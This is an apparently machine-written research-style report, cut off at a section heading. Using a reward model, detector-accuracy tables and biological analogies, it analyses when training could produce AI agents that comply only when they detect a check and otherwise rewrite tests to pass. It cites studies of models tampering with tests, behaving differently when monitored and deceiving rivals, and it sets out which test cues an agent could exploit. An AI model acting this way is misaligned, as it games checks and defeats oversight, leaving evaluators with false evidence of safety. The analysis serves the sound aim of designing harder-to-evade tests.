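# Can selection reach test-conditional behaviour in small steps? Fitness valleys between uniform and conditional strategies

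## What is test-conditional behaviour, and what could block the way to it?

Test-conditional behaviour is following a rule when a test seems to be under way and breaking it otherwise. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) opens its argument about AI agents with the example of drivers who brake for a speed camera and accelerate once past it. The pattern matters for AI because developers use safety tests both to decide whether a model is fit for release and to guide its training. A model that behaves well only under test gets through both, and its clean record is then poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

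Whether training would ever produce such a model depends partly on whether the pattern scores better than its alternatives, and partly on whether training can get there. Training changes a model in small steps and keeps the changes that improve its score, so it may never reach a strategy that scores well once complete if the half-finished versions score badly. Evolutionary biologists have worked on the same problem since the 1930s, and much of the vocabulary below is theirs.

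### One agent, three strategies

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair software. In each training episode, the agent receives a broken program and a set of automatic tests, and it earns reward when the tests pass. It can earn this reward honestly by fixing the program, or it can take a shortcut by rewriting the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. The company forbids the shortcut but cannot check every episode. In checked episodes, a human or automatic inspector reviews the agent's changes and deducts reward for rewritten tests. In unchecked episodes, the shortcut earns the same reward as a real repair.

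The agent can settle into one of two uniform strategies, always complying or always taking the shortcut. Under either, it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Under the test-conditional strategy, it complies when it detects a check and takes the shortcut otherwise. This requires a test detector, which is whatever inside the agent separates checked from unchecked episodes. The detector need not be a distinct component, and it may work badly. It could rely on a cue as simple as a file in the working directory that records whether a reviewer is present. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) left such a file for their models to find in *Training Natural Schemers*.

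Real training runs have produced both uniform strategies. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards determine what language models do, describes coding experiments with OpenAI's o3-mini. Under a weak grader that counted only passed tests, the model learned to modify the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80%. Under a strong grader that penalised tampering, it learned to leave the tests alone. In this report's terms, the first run had only unchecked episodes and the second only checked ones, so neither rewarded the model for telling them apart. Selection has also produced the conditional strategy, at least in a computer simulation of evolution, where digital organisms stopped replicating while under test.

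### Selection by small steps

Reward is a number that scores what the agent did. A policy is the agent's way of behaving, or more exactly, a mapping from states to actions (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2020). Training on reward changes the policy so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Selection here means this process, which requires no foresight from anyone.

A language model's policy is set by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each parameter has a slope, which is how much the expected reward would rise or fall if that number increased by a tiny amount. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that raises expected reward, recalculates the slopes, and repeats this many thousands of times. (Strictly, "descent" refers to reducing a measure of error, but the name is also used when the procedure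 increases reward.) The procedure uses only the slopes at the current parameter values, so a large reward at distant values has no influence on the next step. In reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, the algorithm has to estimate the slopes from episodes the agent has played.

*Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) studies a very simple model of evolution. The population is a fixed number of strings of zeros and ones, each with a fitness. Every generation, the model draws that same number of parents at random, with chances proportional to fitness, and copies them. A string with twice the average fitness therefore leaves two offspring on average. During copying, each digit flips with a small probability, the mutation rate. Mutations occur regardless of their effect on fitness, so only selection gives evolution a direction. Selection depends on a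 string's own fitness, so a mutant gains no advantage from what its descendants might become.

Gradient descent moves a single model in a calculated direction, while evolution tries many random variants in parallel. In both processes, though, each step generally has to be an improvement in itself.

### Three ways for the route to fail

In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape. Each genotype is a location, genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours, and height is fitness (success in leaving offspring). For a model in training, each location is a setting of the parameters and height is average reward. In both cases, selection pushes uphill. A well-known weakness of this picture is that we imagine hills in three dimensions, while a genome or a neural network has thousands or billions, so a path that looks blocked in one direction may be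 open in another.

Suppose now that we line up successive versions of the repair agent, beginning with one that always complies and ending with one that is fully test-conditional, and write down the average reward of each. One possible sequence is

5, 4, 3, 9.

This is a fitness valley. The last version is much the best, but the versions in between all score worse than the first, and selection removes them as they appear. A second possibility is

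5, 5, 5, 9,

which is a plateau. Nothing punishes the intermediate versions, and nothing favours them either. Selection gives no direction until the last step, so the agent or population gets across only by wandering. The third sequence looks harmless:

5, 6, 7, 9.

Every step is an improvement, but if no mutation ever produces the version worth 6, or if the agent never happens to try it, the process stays at 5 because there is nothing better to select.

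*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models valleys and plateaus together. A population can acquire a single mutation that helps at once, or it can pass through an intermediate to a double mutant that is fitter still. If the intermediate has a fitness deficit, the population must cross a valley, and if the deficit is zero, it crosses a plateau. The longer route usually competes with a simpler one. The repair agent, for example, can also raise its reward by getting better at repairing software, and an easy gain of that sort may come first.

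Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield calculated how long an evolving population takes to cross a fitness valley or a plateau, and found that it generally crosses a plateau orders of magnitude faster. They call the plateau an entropy barrier, because the population has to search a large region of equally fit genotypes before it finds a way out. A path along which fitness stays level is therefore usually a much smaller obstacle than one along which fitness first falls, even though selection doesn't help in either case.

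Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked on the missing variant. In their theory the median wait for a new trait to turn up in a large and varied population is

T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ),

where N is the number of individuals, L the length of the genome, μ the mutation rate per letter, and φ the chance that a mutation yields the trait in question. Fitness does not appear in the formula at all. A trait ten times rarer among the possible mutations takes ten times as long to arrive, however good it would be on arrival. And φ varies enormously. Schaper and Louis took the case of RNA, where a sequence of letters folds into a shape, and started from one shape that some 460 million sequences can produce. Single mutations lead from those sequences to 8,638 other shapes. A simulated population of 100 found 4,933 of them in two billion generations and missed the other 3,705. In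 further simulations a common shape took over the population even when a much fitter but rarer one was available in principle.

Reinforcement learning has a similar obstacle. If an agent never rewrites a test during training, it is never rewarded for doing so, and the algorithm has no data from which to estimate how rewriting tests affects reward.

### Unchecked episodes have to pay

All of this assumes that the conditional strategy has higher fitness than the uniform one, which is often not the case. Baum and colleagues show when it does, using the example of an agent that negotiates a deal by email under a duty of confidentiality. The negotiation has stalled, and forwarding someone's private message would close the deal. They distinguish three kinds of episode. If training scores the episode and would detect the breach, an agent that always complies and one that complies conditionally both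 keep the message private and earn the same reward. If the episode is outside training, as most ordinary use is, the two agents may behave quite differently, but neither receives a reward, so the difference has no effect on the model. The conditional agent earns more only when training scores the episode but would miss the breach, because it then forwards the message and closes the deal, while the agent that always complies does not.

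For the repair agent, this means training favours the conditional strategy only if some training episodes are unchecked and the shortcut earns reward in them that honest work would not. Unchecked use after release does not count, and neither do unchecked episodes in which the honest repair was easy, because both agents then collect the same reward. Baum and colleagues accordingly expect the strength of the effect to depend on how heavily training rewards finished tasks, which they call goal pressure, and on how often a task can be finished only by an unnoticed violation.

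If every training episode is checked, uniform compliance and the conditional strategy earn the same reward, so reward doesn't favour behaving differently when unmonitored. Such training still isn't necessarily safe. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tested this case by training a language model, Kimi K2.6, to follow mundane company policies, such as steering customers to the more expensive plan. They scored it only in episodes that it could see were monitored. The gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance nevertheless grew from between 1 and 18 percentage points, depending on the task, to between 43 and 95.

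The model's dependence on monitoring came from traits it had before the reward training. The researchers had given it a strong aim of helping users and a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and it already tended slightly to comply for the sake of the monitor. Reward then strengthened compliance under monitoring and the reasoning behind it, but did not require compliance elsewhere. A control model without those traits developed no such dependence in two of the three tasks and only some in the third, which the researchers attributed to ordinary policy-following. The runs also lasted only 20 training steps, and in some of them the difference between monitored and unmonitored compliance had begun to shrink again. So when uniform and conditional compliance earn equal reward, the outcome depends on the model's prior inclinations, which need not favour uniform compliance. This differs from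 selection producing a conditional strategy because that strategy earns more reward.

### The trouble with a half-built strategy

Even where unchecked episodes are rewarded, selection may not reach the conditional strategy. *The Truth Was Never Gone (2026)* gives an example with a cue other than testing. The experiment trained language models to answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. With allies and rivals equally common, a model that always told the truth averaged −0.50, one that always deceived averaged +0.25, and one that told the two apart averaged +1.25. Three of the four model families never reached the conditional strategy. One model, from the Qwen family, went from always telling the truth to always deceiving, an improvement of 0.75 that still left it 1.00 below the conditional strategy.

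The researchers then changed the rewards to +1 for the answer that suited the role and −2 for the other. Both uniform strategies now averaged −0.50, and a Qwen model of the same size learned to deceive rivals 99.6% of the time and tell allies the truth 99.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the positive payoff for indiscriminate deception may have contributed to the earlier failures, but the runs do not isolate the cause, and a fitness valley is one of several possible explanations.

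A fitness valley might block the way to test-conditional behaviour because the strategy needs both a test detector and behavioural divergence. Behavioural divergence is the difference between how often the agent takes the shortcut when its detector indicates no test and how often it does so when the detector indicates a test. Training presumably has to build up both, and in the meantime the agent acts on poor information. If it begins to diverge while its detector is still bad, it takes some of its shortcuts in checked episodes, and the penalties may outweigh the gains from the other shortcuts.

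In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, David Wheaton makes a similar argument about deceptive AI in general. He argues that gradient descent follows the slope for each property separately, so it does not favour either of two properties that help only in combination. The blog post *Demons in Imperfect Search* illustrates the wider hazard with a fable about a ball that follows only the local slope and misses a steep drop behind a small bump. The post also suggests that feedback can make such bumps grow, so that imperfect search ends up somewhere quite different from what its designers intended.

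An example with invented numbers shows how such a valley could arise. Suppose half of the training episodes are checked. Uniform compliance scores 0, while a shortcut adds 1 in an unchecked episode and subtracts 3 in a checked one. The detector is right six times in ten in both kinds of episode. An agent that takes the shortcut whenever the detector classifies an episode as unchecked gains 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30 from the unchecked episodes and loses 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.60 in the checked ones, for a total of −0.30. If it follows the detector only half of the time and otherwise complies, it scores −0.15. With a perfect detector that it always followed, it would score +0.50. The score therefore falls from 0 to −0.15 and then −0.30 before it rises to +0.50.

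But that sequence depends on both the payoffs, whose break-even point can be calculated with a short formula, and the order of the steps. Suppose the same agent keeps complying everywhere while its detector improves, perhaps because reading its surroundings correctly helps with other work, and its behaviour diverges only afterwards. Its average reward then stays at 0 until the detector is good enough for a shortcut to increase it, and rises from there, so this route has a plateau but no valley.

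## When does a half-built detector score worse than a uniform strategy?

The break-even point depends on how often inspectors check the agent, how much the agent gains from the shortcut, how much it loses when caught, and how well the detector works. The model below combines these factors in one equation. The model, derivations and numbers are this report's own unless the text names a source.

### A reward model

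Suppose inspectors check a share p of the training episodes, where an episode counts as checked only if the inspection would catch the shortcut. For example, if inspectors review half of the episodes and miss one rewritten test in five, p is 0.4. The shortcut scores g more than honest work in an unchecked episode and c less in a checked one.

The detector's hit rate, h, is the fraction of checked episodes in which it indicates a test. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the same fraction for unchecked episodes. A perfect detector has h = 1 and f = 0, and a useless one has h = f. The agent takes the shortcut at rate a when the detector indicates no test and at rate b when it indicates a test, so its behavioural divergence is a − b.

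In unchecked episodes the detector indicates no test with probability 1 − f and a test with probability f, which gives an overall shortcut rate of (1 − f)a + fb. The rate in checked episodes is (1 − h)a + hb. Weighting each rate by what the shortcut is worth there, and by how common such episodes are, gives the average reward:

R = (1 − p)g[(1 − f)a + fb] − pc[(1 − h)a + hb].

An agent that always complies has a = b = 0 and scores 0. One that always takes the shortcut has a = b = 1 and scores (1 − p)g − pc. The detector's quality doesn't affect either score, because neither agent acts on its output.

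### Starting from uniform compliance

Now let the complying agent begin to take the shortcut when its detector indicates no test, so that a rises slightly above zero while b stays there. For each unit of a, the agent gains (1 − p)g(1 − f) in unchecked episodes and loses pc(1 − h) in checked ones. Divergence therefore pays only if

(1 − f)/(1 − h) > K, where K = pc/((1 − p)g).

The left side is how many times more often "no test" occurs in unchecked episodes than in checked ones. K is what an agent loses in checked episodes by always taking the shortcut, divided by what it gains in unchecked ones. Of the two uniform strategies, compliance is better when K is above 1 and the shortcut is better when K is below 1.

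With a fixed detector, reward is linear in a, so it either rises or falls all the way to full divergence. Partial divergence therefore doesn't create a fitness valley by itself. A valley can form only if the detector improves after the agent has begun to act on it.

The repair agent from the earlier example had p = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 3, which gives K = 3. The table shows its score when it follows its detector completely (a = 1, b = 0) and the detector is equally accurate in both kinds of episode.

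| Detector is right | (1 − f)/(1 − h) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 | −0.50 |
| 60% | 1.5 | −0.30 |
| 70% | 2.3 | −0.10 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | +0.10 |
| 90% | 9 | +0.30 |
| 100% | no limit | +0.50 |

With h = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the agent gains 0.35 from unchecked episodes and loses 0.45 in checked ones. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, it gains 0.40 and loses 0.30. The break-even accuracy is K/(1 + K), which is 75% here. Below that, a complying agent does better by ignoring its detector, even if the detector is right well over half the time.

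### Starting from the shortcut

An agent may also start out taking the shortcut everywhere, having learned to do so before anyone inspected its work. It becomes test-conditional by starting to comply when the detector indicates a test, which lowers b from 1. This change avoids a loss of pch in checked episodes and gives up (1 − p)gf in unchecked ones, so it raises the agent's score if h/f > 1/K.

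With K = 3 the threshold is one third, and every detector that is no worse than chance exceeds it. The same 70% detector that lowers the complying agent's score by 0.10 raises the shortcut-taking agent's score from −1 to −0.10. Whether a half-built detector lies in a fitness valley therefore depends on which uniform strategy the agent started with.

With the 70% detector, lowering b raises reward by 0.90 per unit and lowering a raises it by 0.10 per unit, so both rates should fall, and the best end point is uniform compliance. But if training changed the two rates directly and in proportion to their slopes, b would fall nine times as fast as a and reach zero while a was still about 0.89. The agent would then be almost fully test-conditional, and it would stay that way if training stopped before a fell further. With the 80% detector, lowering a no longer raises reward, so the climb in reward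 ends at the conditional strategy.

The valley appears on this side when K is below 1. Take p = 0.2 with the same payoffs, so that K = 0.75 and the uniform shortcut scores +0.20. With a detector that is right 55% of the time, the conditional agent scores +0.17, which is worse than taking the shortcut everywhere. With one that is right 60% of the time, it scores +0.24. The required accuracy is low because the two uniform strategies score nearly the same. It rises as K moves away from 1 in either direction, and at K = 1 any detector better than chance is accurate enough.

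The same equation fits the experiment with allies and rivals described above, with deceiving a rival in place of the unchecked shortcut and deceiving an ally in place of the checked one. Compared with always telling the truth, deception gained 1.75 on average from rivals and lost 1.00 from allies, so K was 0.57. A model that deceived everyone would have gained by telling apparent allies the truth only if it recognised the roles correctly more than 64% of the time. Under the revised rewards, the gain and the loss were both 1.50, so K was 1 and any accuracy above 50% would have been enough. This lower threshold is consistent with the better results under the revised rewards, though the models may have known all along whom they were addressing.

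### Why a free detector never scores below both

A rearrangement of the equation shows how bad a half-built strategy can get. Write q for the shortcut rate in unchecked episodes, so that q = (1 − f)a + fb. Subtracting the rate in checked episodes from q leaves (h − f)(a − b), which means that the rate in checked episodes is q − (h − f)(a − b). Substituting both into the equation for R gives

R = q[(1 − p)g − pc] + pc(h − f)(a − b).

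The first term is what an agent would score if it ignored the detector and took the shortcut at rate q everywhere. It always lies between the scores of the two uniform strategies. The second term is what the agent gains by avoiding some penalties. It is zero if the detector is useless or the behaviour is uniform, and positive if the detector is better than chance and the agent takes more shortcuts when no test seems to be under way.

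For the repair agent with the 70% detector, the first term is −0.70 and the second is +0.60, so the total is again −0.10. That is well above the uniform shortcut's score of −1 and slightly below compliance's score of 0. A detector that adds no penalty of its own and doesn't mislead can never make the agent score below both uniform strategies. But it can make the agent score below its current strategy, which is enough to block a process that proceeds by small improvements.

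The second term is also a product, so improving the detector adds nothing to reward while a = b, and diverging adds nothing to this term while h = f. A later section discusses what this means for the gradients of a network that has to learn the detector and the divergence together.

### A cautious threshold removes the valley

The detectors so far return only yes or no, with error rates that the agent has to accept. Evidence usually comes in degrees, so the agent must choose how much of it to require. Signal detection theory is the standard treatment of that choice. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, illustrate it with judging from a scowl whether somebody is angry. Angry people scowl harder on average, but some people scowl when they concentrate, so any given scowl could come from either group. The perceiver sets a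 threshold of scowl intensity, called a criterion, above which a face counts as angry. A lower threshold catches more of the angry faces but produces more false alarms.

How well a detector can tell two groups apart depends on how much their signals overlap. If the signal follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread, the usual measure of separation is d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The best threshold depends on how common each group is and how much harm each kind of error does. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes how monkeys choosing between two responses shift their threshold when one response earns a larger reward, so that they choose that response on a greater share of trials.

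The same reasoning applies to phenotypic plasticity, an organism's ability to change form in response to its surroundings. In *Assessment and the regulation of adaptive phenotypic plasticity*, Hill, Pfennig and Pfennig consider prey that grow defences when they sense a predator. Missing a real predator often reduces fitness more than a false alarm does, so selection should lower the threshold for the response until faint traces of a predator trigger it. They add that few researchers have examined whether developmental systems do evolve this way.

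The repair agent is in the prey's position. A missed check lowers its score by 3, while a false alarm lowers it by only the 1 that the shortcut would have added. Suppose that checked and unchecked episodes produce signals one standard deviation apart (d′ = 1). With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the detector is right 69% of the time in both kinds of episode, and the agent scores about −0.12.

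A better rule is to take the shortcut only where the signal is more than K times as likely in an unchecked episode as in a checked one. With K = 3, this puts the threshold about 1.1 standard deviations to the cautious side of the midpoint. The agent then takes the shortcut in only 27% of unchecked episodes and 5.5% of checked ones. It gains 0.137 and loses 0.082, for a score of about +0.055, so changing the threshold removes the valley even though the evidence is the same.

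| Distance between signals (d′) | Score, midpoint threshold | Score, best threshold | Shortcut rate in unchecked episodes, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.002 | 3% |
| 1 | −0.12 | +0.055 | 27% |
| 2 | +0.18 | +0.25 | 67% |

Small steps can also reach the better threshold. Uniform compliance is the same as setting the threshold so cautiously that every episode counts as a test. If the threshold is relaxed slightly, the policy stops complying only in the episodes with the strongest signs of being unchecked. With bell curves of equal spread, these episodes are safe enough to be worth the risk, however poor the detector. Reward therefore rises from the first step until the threshold reaches its best position.

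The rise may be very gentle, however. At d′ = 0.5 the best available gain is about 0.002, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 0.5. A training process that estimates reward from a limited number of episodes would have trouble distinguishing such a small rise from a plateau.

Biologists have reached a similar conclusion about plasticity. According to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, individuals should evolve to be as plastic as possible if nothing constrains plasticity, even when cues are sparse or barely informative. If using a weak cue carries no fitness penalty, an organism can always respond to it slightly.

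The argument holds only if the evidence comes in degrees. An agent whose only cue is whether a file is present cannot choose a more cautious threshold. If the cue points the right way 70% of the time, (1 − f)/(1 − h) is 2.3 however the agent uses it, so with K = 3 acting on it loses reward. Following the cue only some of the time reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. The general condition for a gain is that some observation is more than K times as likely in unchecked episodes as in checked ones.

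With a yes-or-no cue, the detector can still improve before behaviour diverges, as described earlier, but only if detection can change without changing behaviour. Hill and colleagues describe organisms in which this seems possible and others in which it hardly is. Spadefoot toad tadpoles can develop into omnivores or into carnivores that eat shrimp and other tadpoles. Researchers found four genetic regions associated with the body form and nine with how well the animal matched its form to conditions, which suggests that detection and response can evolve separately. In the eyes of a cichlid fish, however, the proteins that sense light are also the trait that changes in response to it, so a mutation can hardly improve the sensing without changing the response.

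### When the detector costs something to run

Suppose now that having a detector deducts a fixed amount from the agent's score in every episode, whether or not the agent acts on it. Let the penalty for a caught shortcut be c = 1, so that K = 1 and both uniform strategies score 0. A detector that is right 55% of the time then gives the conditional agent a score of 0.05 before the deduction. If the deduction is 0.08, the agent scores −0.03, below both uniform strategies, which was impossible without the deduction.

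If running the detector lowers an agent's score, the route around the valley is also blocked. An agent that carries the detector but still complies everywhere now scores −0.08 instead of 0, so selection works against it. The detector has to be right 58% of the time before an agent that acts on it scores as well as one that has no detector and always complies. With the original penalty of 3, the required accuracy rises from 75% to 79%.

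Biologists have looked for such costs in plastic organisms for decades. *Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity* reports a proposal that most of the costs and limits in the literature are forms of two: the cost of a mismatch between form and environment, often due to unreliable cues, and the cost of being able to change at all. In the reward model, the detector's errors correspond to the mismatch, and its running cost corresponds to the ability to change.

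Murren, Auld and colleagues (2015), in *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity*, illustrate the difference with water fleas, which grow a spine on their heads when the water carries chemicals from predators. One genotype always grows a short spine, another always grows a long one, and a third switches between them. Where there are no predators, the fixed long-spined type does worse than the fixed short-spined type because it has grown a defence it doesn't need, which is a cost of the phenotype. A cost of plasticity would appear if the switching type left fewer offspring than the fixed long-spined type where there are predators, even though both have the same long spine. If plasticity itself has a cost, the switching type should also do worse than the fixed short-spined type where there are no predators.

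Experiments rarely find that plasticity lowers fitness. Murren and colleagues re-examine a meta-analysis of 536 tests, in which 262 coefficients were positive, 262 were negative and 12 were zero. This balance would be expected if plasticity had no systematic effect on fitness. More results were statistically significant than chance alone would produce, about equally in both directions, but they point out that unreported null results and small samples could explain the excess.

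Long-term laboratory evolution gives more direct evidence. The bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can form spores when food runs short. In one experiment that Murren and colleagues discuss, five populations spent 6,000 generations in conditions where sporulation gave no advantage, and all five lost the ability. If maintaining sporulation had reduced fitness, selection should have removed it faster than harmful mutations alone would have. In four populations, there was no detectable reduction in fitness from maintaining it. In the fifth, selection did seem to have removed sporulation, but the responsible mutation may have spread only because it sat alongside a beneficial one. Unused machinery can therefore decay even if maintaining it did not reduce fitness. Murren and colleagues expect regulatory machinery to reduce fitness only slightly in most organisms, with possible exceptions for large brains,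 complex immune systems and learning.

There are reasons to be careful with these null results. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XI* points out that researchers have mostly tested traits already known to be highly plastic. Costs should be lowest in these traits, since low costs would have allowed the plasticity to evolve. In that paper's simulations, even relatively low costs selected against plasticity. *The role of phenotypic plasticity in the establishment of range margins* adds that costs could be slight at low and moderate levels of plasticity and steep at high levels. Such costs would limit plasticity but be hard to detect in most organisms.

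De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, give a statistical reason why experiments can miss a fitness loss caused by plasticity. The usual experiment raises the same genotypes in two environments and tests whether the more plastic ones have lower fitness. But organisms in good condition, meaning those with plenty of resources, may be able to sustain more plasticity, and they also tend to be fitter for other reasons. In their simplest model, the loss is visible only if it exceeds the whole fitness advantage of being in good condition. Otherwise plasticity looks harmless or even beneficial.

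A cost of plasticity measured in one environment can also be a poor guide to which strategy wins in competition. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus* (Kalirad and Sommer, 2024) compares two strains of a nematode worm that can grow either a predatory mouth or one suited to eating bacteria. One strain always grows the predatory mouth, while the other grows it far more often on one bacterial diet than on another. The plastic strain laid fewer eggs on the diet that induced the predatory mouth, as expected if plasticity has a cost, while the fixed strain laid more. Kalirad and Sommer then put these figures into a model of many connected populations, where variation in diet over space and time could reduce the plastic strain's actual disadvantage.

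This work gives little support to the idea that maintaining a detector usually reduces fitness enough to block conditional strategies, though it can't rule out small reductions. A small reduction matters most at the start, when a weak detector provides almost no benefit to offset it. None of these experiments measures the equivalent effect for a test detector in a language model, which would be whatever penalty training places on the extra computation, perhaps through a penalty on long reasoning. That penalty could be close to zero if the model already processes the same cues for other tasks.

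### Costs from rebuilding the rest of the system

A conditional strategy may also be hard to reach because the changes that build it disturb something else. Miras (2024), in *Exploring the costs of phenotypic plasticity for evolvable digital organisms*, isolated this kind of disadvantage in simulated modular robots. Each robot had to travel in one direction and then another, for 30 seconds each, and a perfectly reliable signal indicated the direction. The signal could alter the brain, or both brain and body, of plastic robots, but had no effect on the others. Robots were not penalised for using energy or information, so any remaining disadvantage of plasticity had to come from the way genes affected one another or from an unforeseen effect of the set-up.

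When the directions were right and left, the plastic robots did much better than the fixed robots, which barely moved. When they were right and down, plasticity didn't help significantly, because a fixed robot could compromise by moving diagonally. In both cases the plastic robots were slower than robots that had evolved to travel in only one direction, even though the plastic robots had a perfect detector from the beginning. Miras also mapped how speed varied across body designs for the right-and-down task and found more scattered peaks for the robots with plastic bodies and brains, which makes small-step search harder. The maps covered only some of the robots' traits, so Miras treats them as partial evidence.

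Bacteria have made the transition more easily. Yi and Dean (2016), in *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off*, put five populations of *E. coli* through about 150 cycles of growing in a rich medium and swimming up a nutrient gradient. Swimming uses energy that could go into growth. The bacteria initially became better swimmers, but from about the second week, further improvement came with slower growth. By the sixth week, the populations were close to the best compromise possible with a fixed allocation of energy.

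In the eighth week, the cells got past this limit. They now swam more slowly while food was plentiful, and more of them swam as it ran out, shortly before the swimming test. Yi and Dean traced the change to a single amino-acid replacement in FliA, a protein that regulates the swimming machinery. When they put only this mutation into bacteria, it raised fitness through both growth and swimming. One mutation therefore produced the new conditional pattern without crossing a fitness valley. But it altered an existing response rather than building a detector from nothing, since the ancestor's swimming speed already rose and fell over the growth cycle.

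### Reversed cues and elimination after one failure

A detector that is wrong more often than right can push an agent's score below both uniform strategies, even if running the detector doesn't itself lower the score. In the rearranged equation, h − f is then negative, and so is the second term as long as the agent still takes more shortcuts when the detector indicates no test. For the repair agent, a detector that is right 20% of the time gives a score of −1.10, compared with −1 for always taking the shortcut.

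Selection wouldn't build such a strategy from a uniform start, since attaching the opposite response to the same cue would score higher. The danger arises when a cue's meaning changes after the agent has come to rely on it. Hill and colleagues give the example of green sea turtles, whose sex depends on nest temperature. Rising temperatures have made some populations heavily female, which may leave some adults without mates. Hill and colleagues expect selection to remove sensitivity to an unreliable cue or replace the cue with a better one. A tester who swapped the signs of checked and unchecked episodes halfway through training would put a conditional agent in the same position as the turtles, at least until it learned what the signs now meant.

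Under average reward, gains in some episodes can make up for penalties in others, but not under a rule that discards an agent after its first failed test. Suppose an agent takes the shortcut whenever it fails to recognise a test, and it misses 10% of tests. Its chance of surviving 20 tests is 0.9^20, or about 12%, while an agent that always complies survives them all.

With the cautious threshold from the d′ = 1 example, a detector misses 5.5% of tests and has about a 32% chance of getting through 20 of them. With the midpoint threshold, it misses 31% and has less than a 0.1% chance. To have an even chance, it must miss no more than 3.4%. If surviving agents are copied between tests in proportion to their reward, offsetting each 10% loss takes a gain of more than 11% in the same round. Elimination therefore extends the range over which a half-built detector is worse than none, even where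 it would already earn a higher average reward.

### When a mixture outgrows both pure strategies

In the reward model, an agent that has no useful detector and takes the shortcut some of the time never scores above both uniform strategies, because its score is an average of theirs. It can score above both if selection acts on the long-run growth of a whole population of copies, and the copies face the same risk at the same time.

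Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse this case. Copies of an AI agent choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two, and which one it rewards is the same for every copy. Those that chose the rewarded action produce a fixed number of new copies, m, and the rest produce none. If the environment rewards the task with probability P, and a share x of the copies chooses the task, the long-run growth rate is

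log m + P log x + (1 − P) log(1 − x).

This is highest when x = P, so the population grows fastest if it divides its copies in the same proportion as the environment's rewards.

In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. A copy that always chose the task would succeed 80% of the time, while one that chose the task 80% of the time and conduct 20% would succeed 68% of the time. But a population that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average. With two new copies per success, the 80/20 mixture grows by about 21% a generation in the long run, while a population that splits evenly between task and conduct stays the same size.

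The advantage comes entirely from the shared risk. If each copy faced an independent draw, good and bad luck would average out within every generation, and always choosing the task would be best. Brennan and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which all copies share the draw in half of the generations, and find that the best share for the task is 88%. The exact figures rest on strong assumptions, including that a failed copy leaves nothing.

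Biologists call this kind of mixing bet-hedging. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2013), in *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough*, study how it combines with unreliable cues, using annual desert plants as an example. A seed that germinates before a drought dies, while a dormant seed can wait for another year. Drought comes in 40% of years overall, but in 20% of years with good early rain and 60% of years with poor early rain. The best strategy responds to the cue but still hedges against its being wrong, with 80% of seeds germinating after good early rain and 40% after poor.

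They then let the rain fall unevenly, so that individual seeds receive different cues. In good seasons 20% of seeds get little rain, and in poor seasons 40% get plenty. If every seed germinates when its own patch is wet, the same 80% and 40% germinate as before. Each seed now has worse information. Only two thirds of the seeds that get good rain escape drought, and half of those that get poor rain would have escaped it too. But the population does as well as before, because the errors of individual seeds supply the variety it needs.

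For a conditional strategy, this means a noisy detector can benefit a population more than its average reward suggests, provided the copies make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model that read the same cue in the same way would tend to fail together, and hedging is meant to guard against such shared failures. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not provide this extra benefit, because it raises average reward over many episodes, so the earlier equation applies. Growth matters where people keep, copy or discard whole agents, and Brennan and colleagues mention customers who give the next job to the agent that finished the last one. Their experiments used small neural networks, and they do not claim to have shown the same mechanism in deployed language models.

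### What a tester can change

Testers can set p and c, and they can influence h and f by making their tests more or less like ordinary work. They have less control over g, which depends on how much easier the shortcut is than an honest solution.

Checking more episodes and penalising shortcuts more heavily both raise K, but they affect the conditional strategy's gain differently. A tester who can check only one episode in twenty, instead of half, could keep K at 3 by raising the penalty from 3 to 57. The conditional strategy would still need the same quality of detector to break even. But 95% of episodes would now go unchecked instead of 50%, so with d′ = 1 and the best threshold the strategy would gain about 0.104 instead of 0.055, nearly twice as much.

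The opposite change is more useful. Starting from p = 0.5 and c = 3, tripling the penalty raises K to 9 and cuts the best gain at d′ = 1 from 0.055 to about 0.007. Keeping the original penalty but checking three quarters of the episodes also gives K = 9, and cuts the gain to about 0.003 because fewer unchecked episodes remain to exploit.

Making tests harder to recognise changes the other side of the inequality. Halving the distance between the signals, from d′ = 1 to d′ = 0.5, reduces the best gain to 0.002 without changing the penalty or the number of checks. This assumes that the signals follow bell curves, and one careless detail in the tests can undo the reduction. If a cue appears in 1% of unchecked episodes and never in checked ones, taking the shortcut only when that cue appears earns 0.005 when half of the episodes are unchecked. Increasing c does not change that figure, because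 the agent is never caught.

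## How did digital organisms come to behave differently under test?

Selection has produced test-conditional behaviour in Avida, a research platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. The behaviour was unintended, and the researcher who found it had to try more than once to get rid of it. Later Avida experiments recorded the steps by which programs came to act differently in two environments, though these experiments involved no tests.

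### Programs that copy themselves

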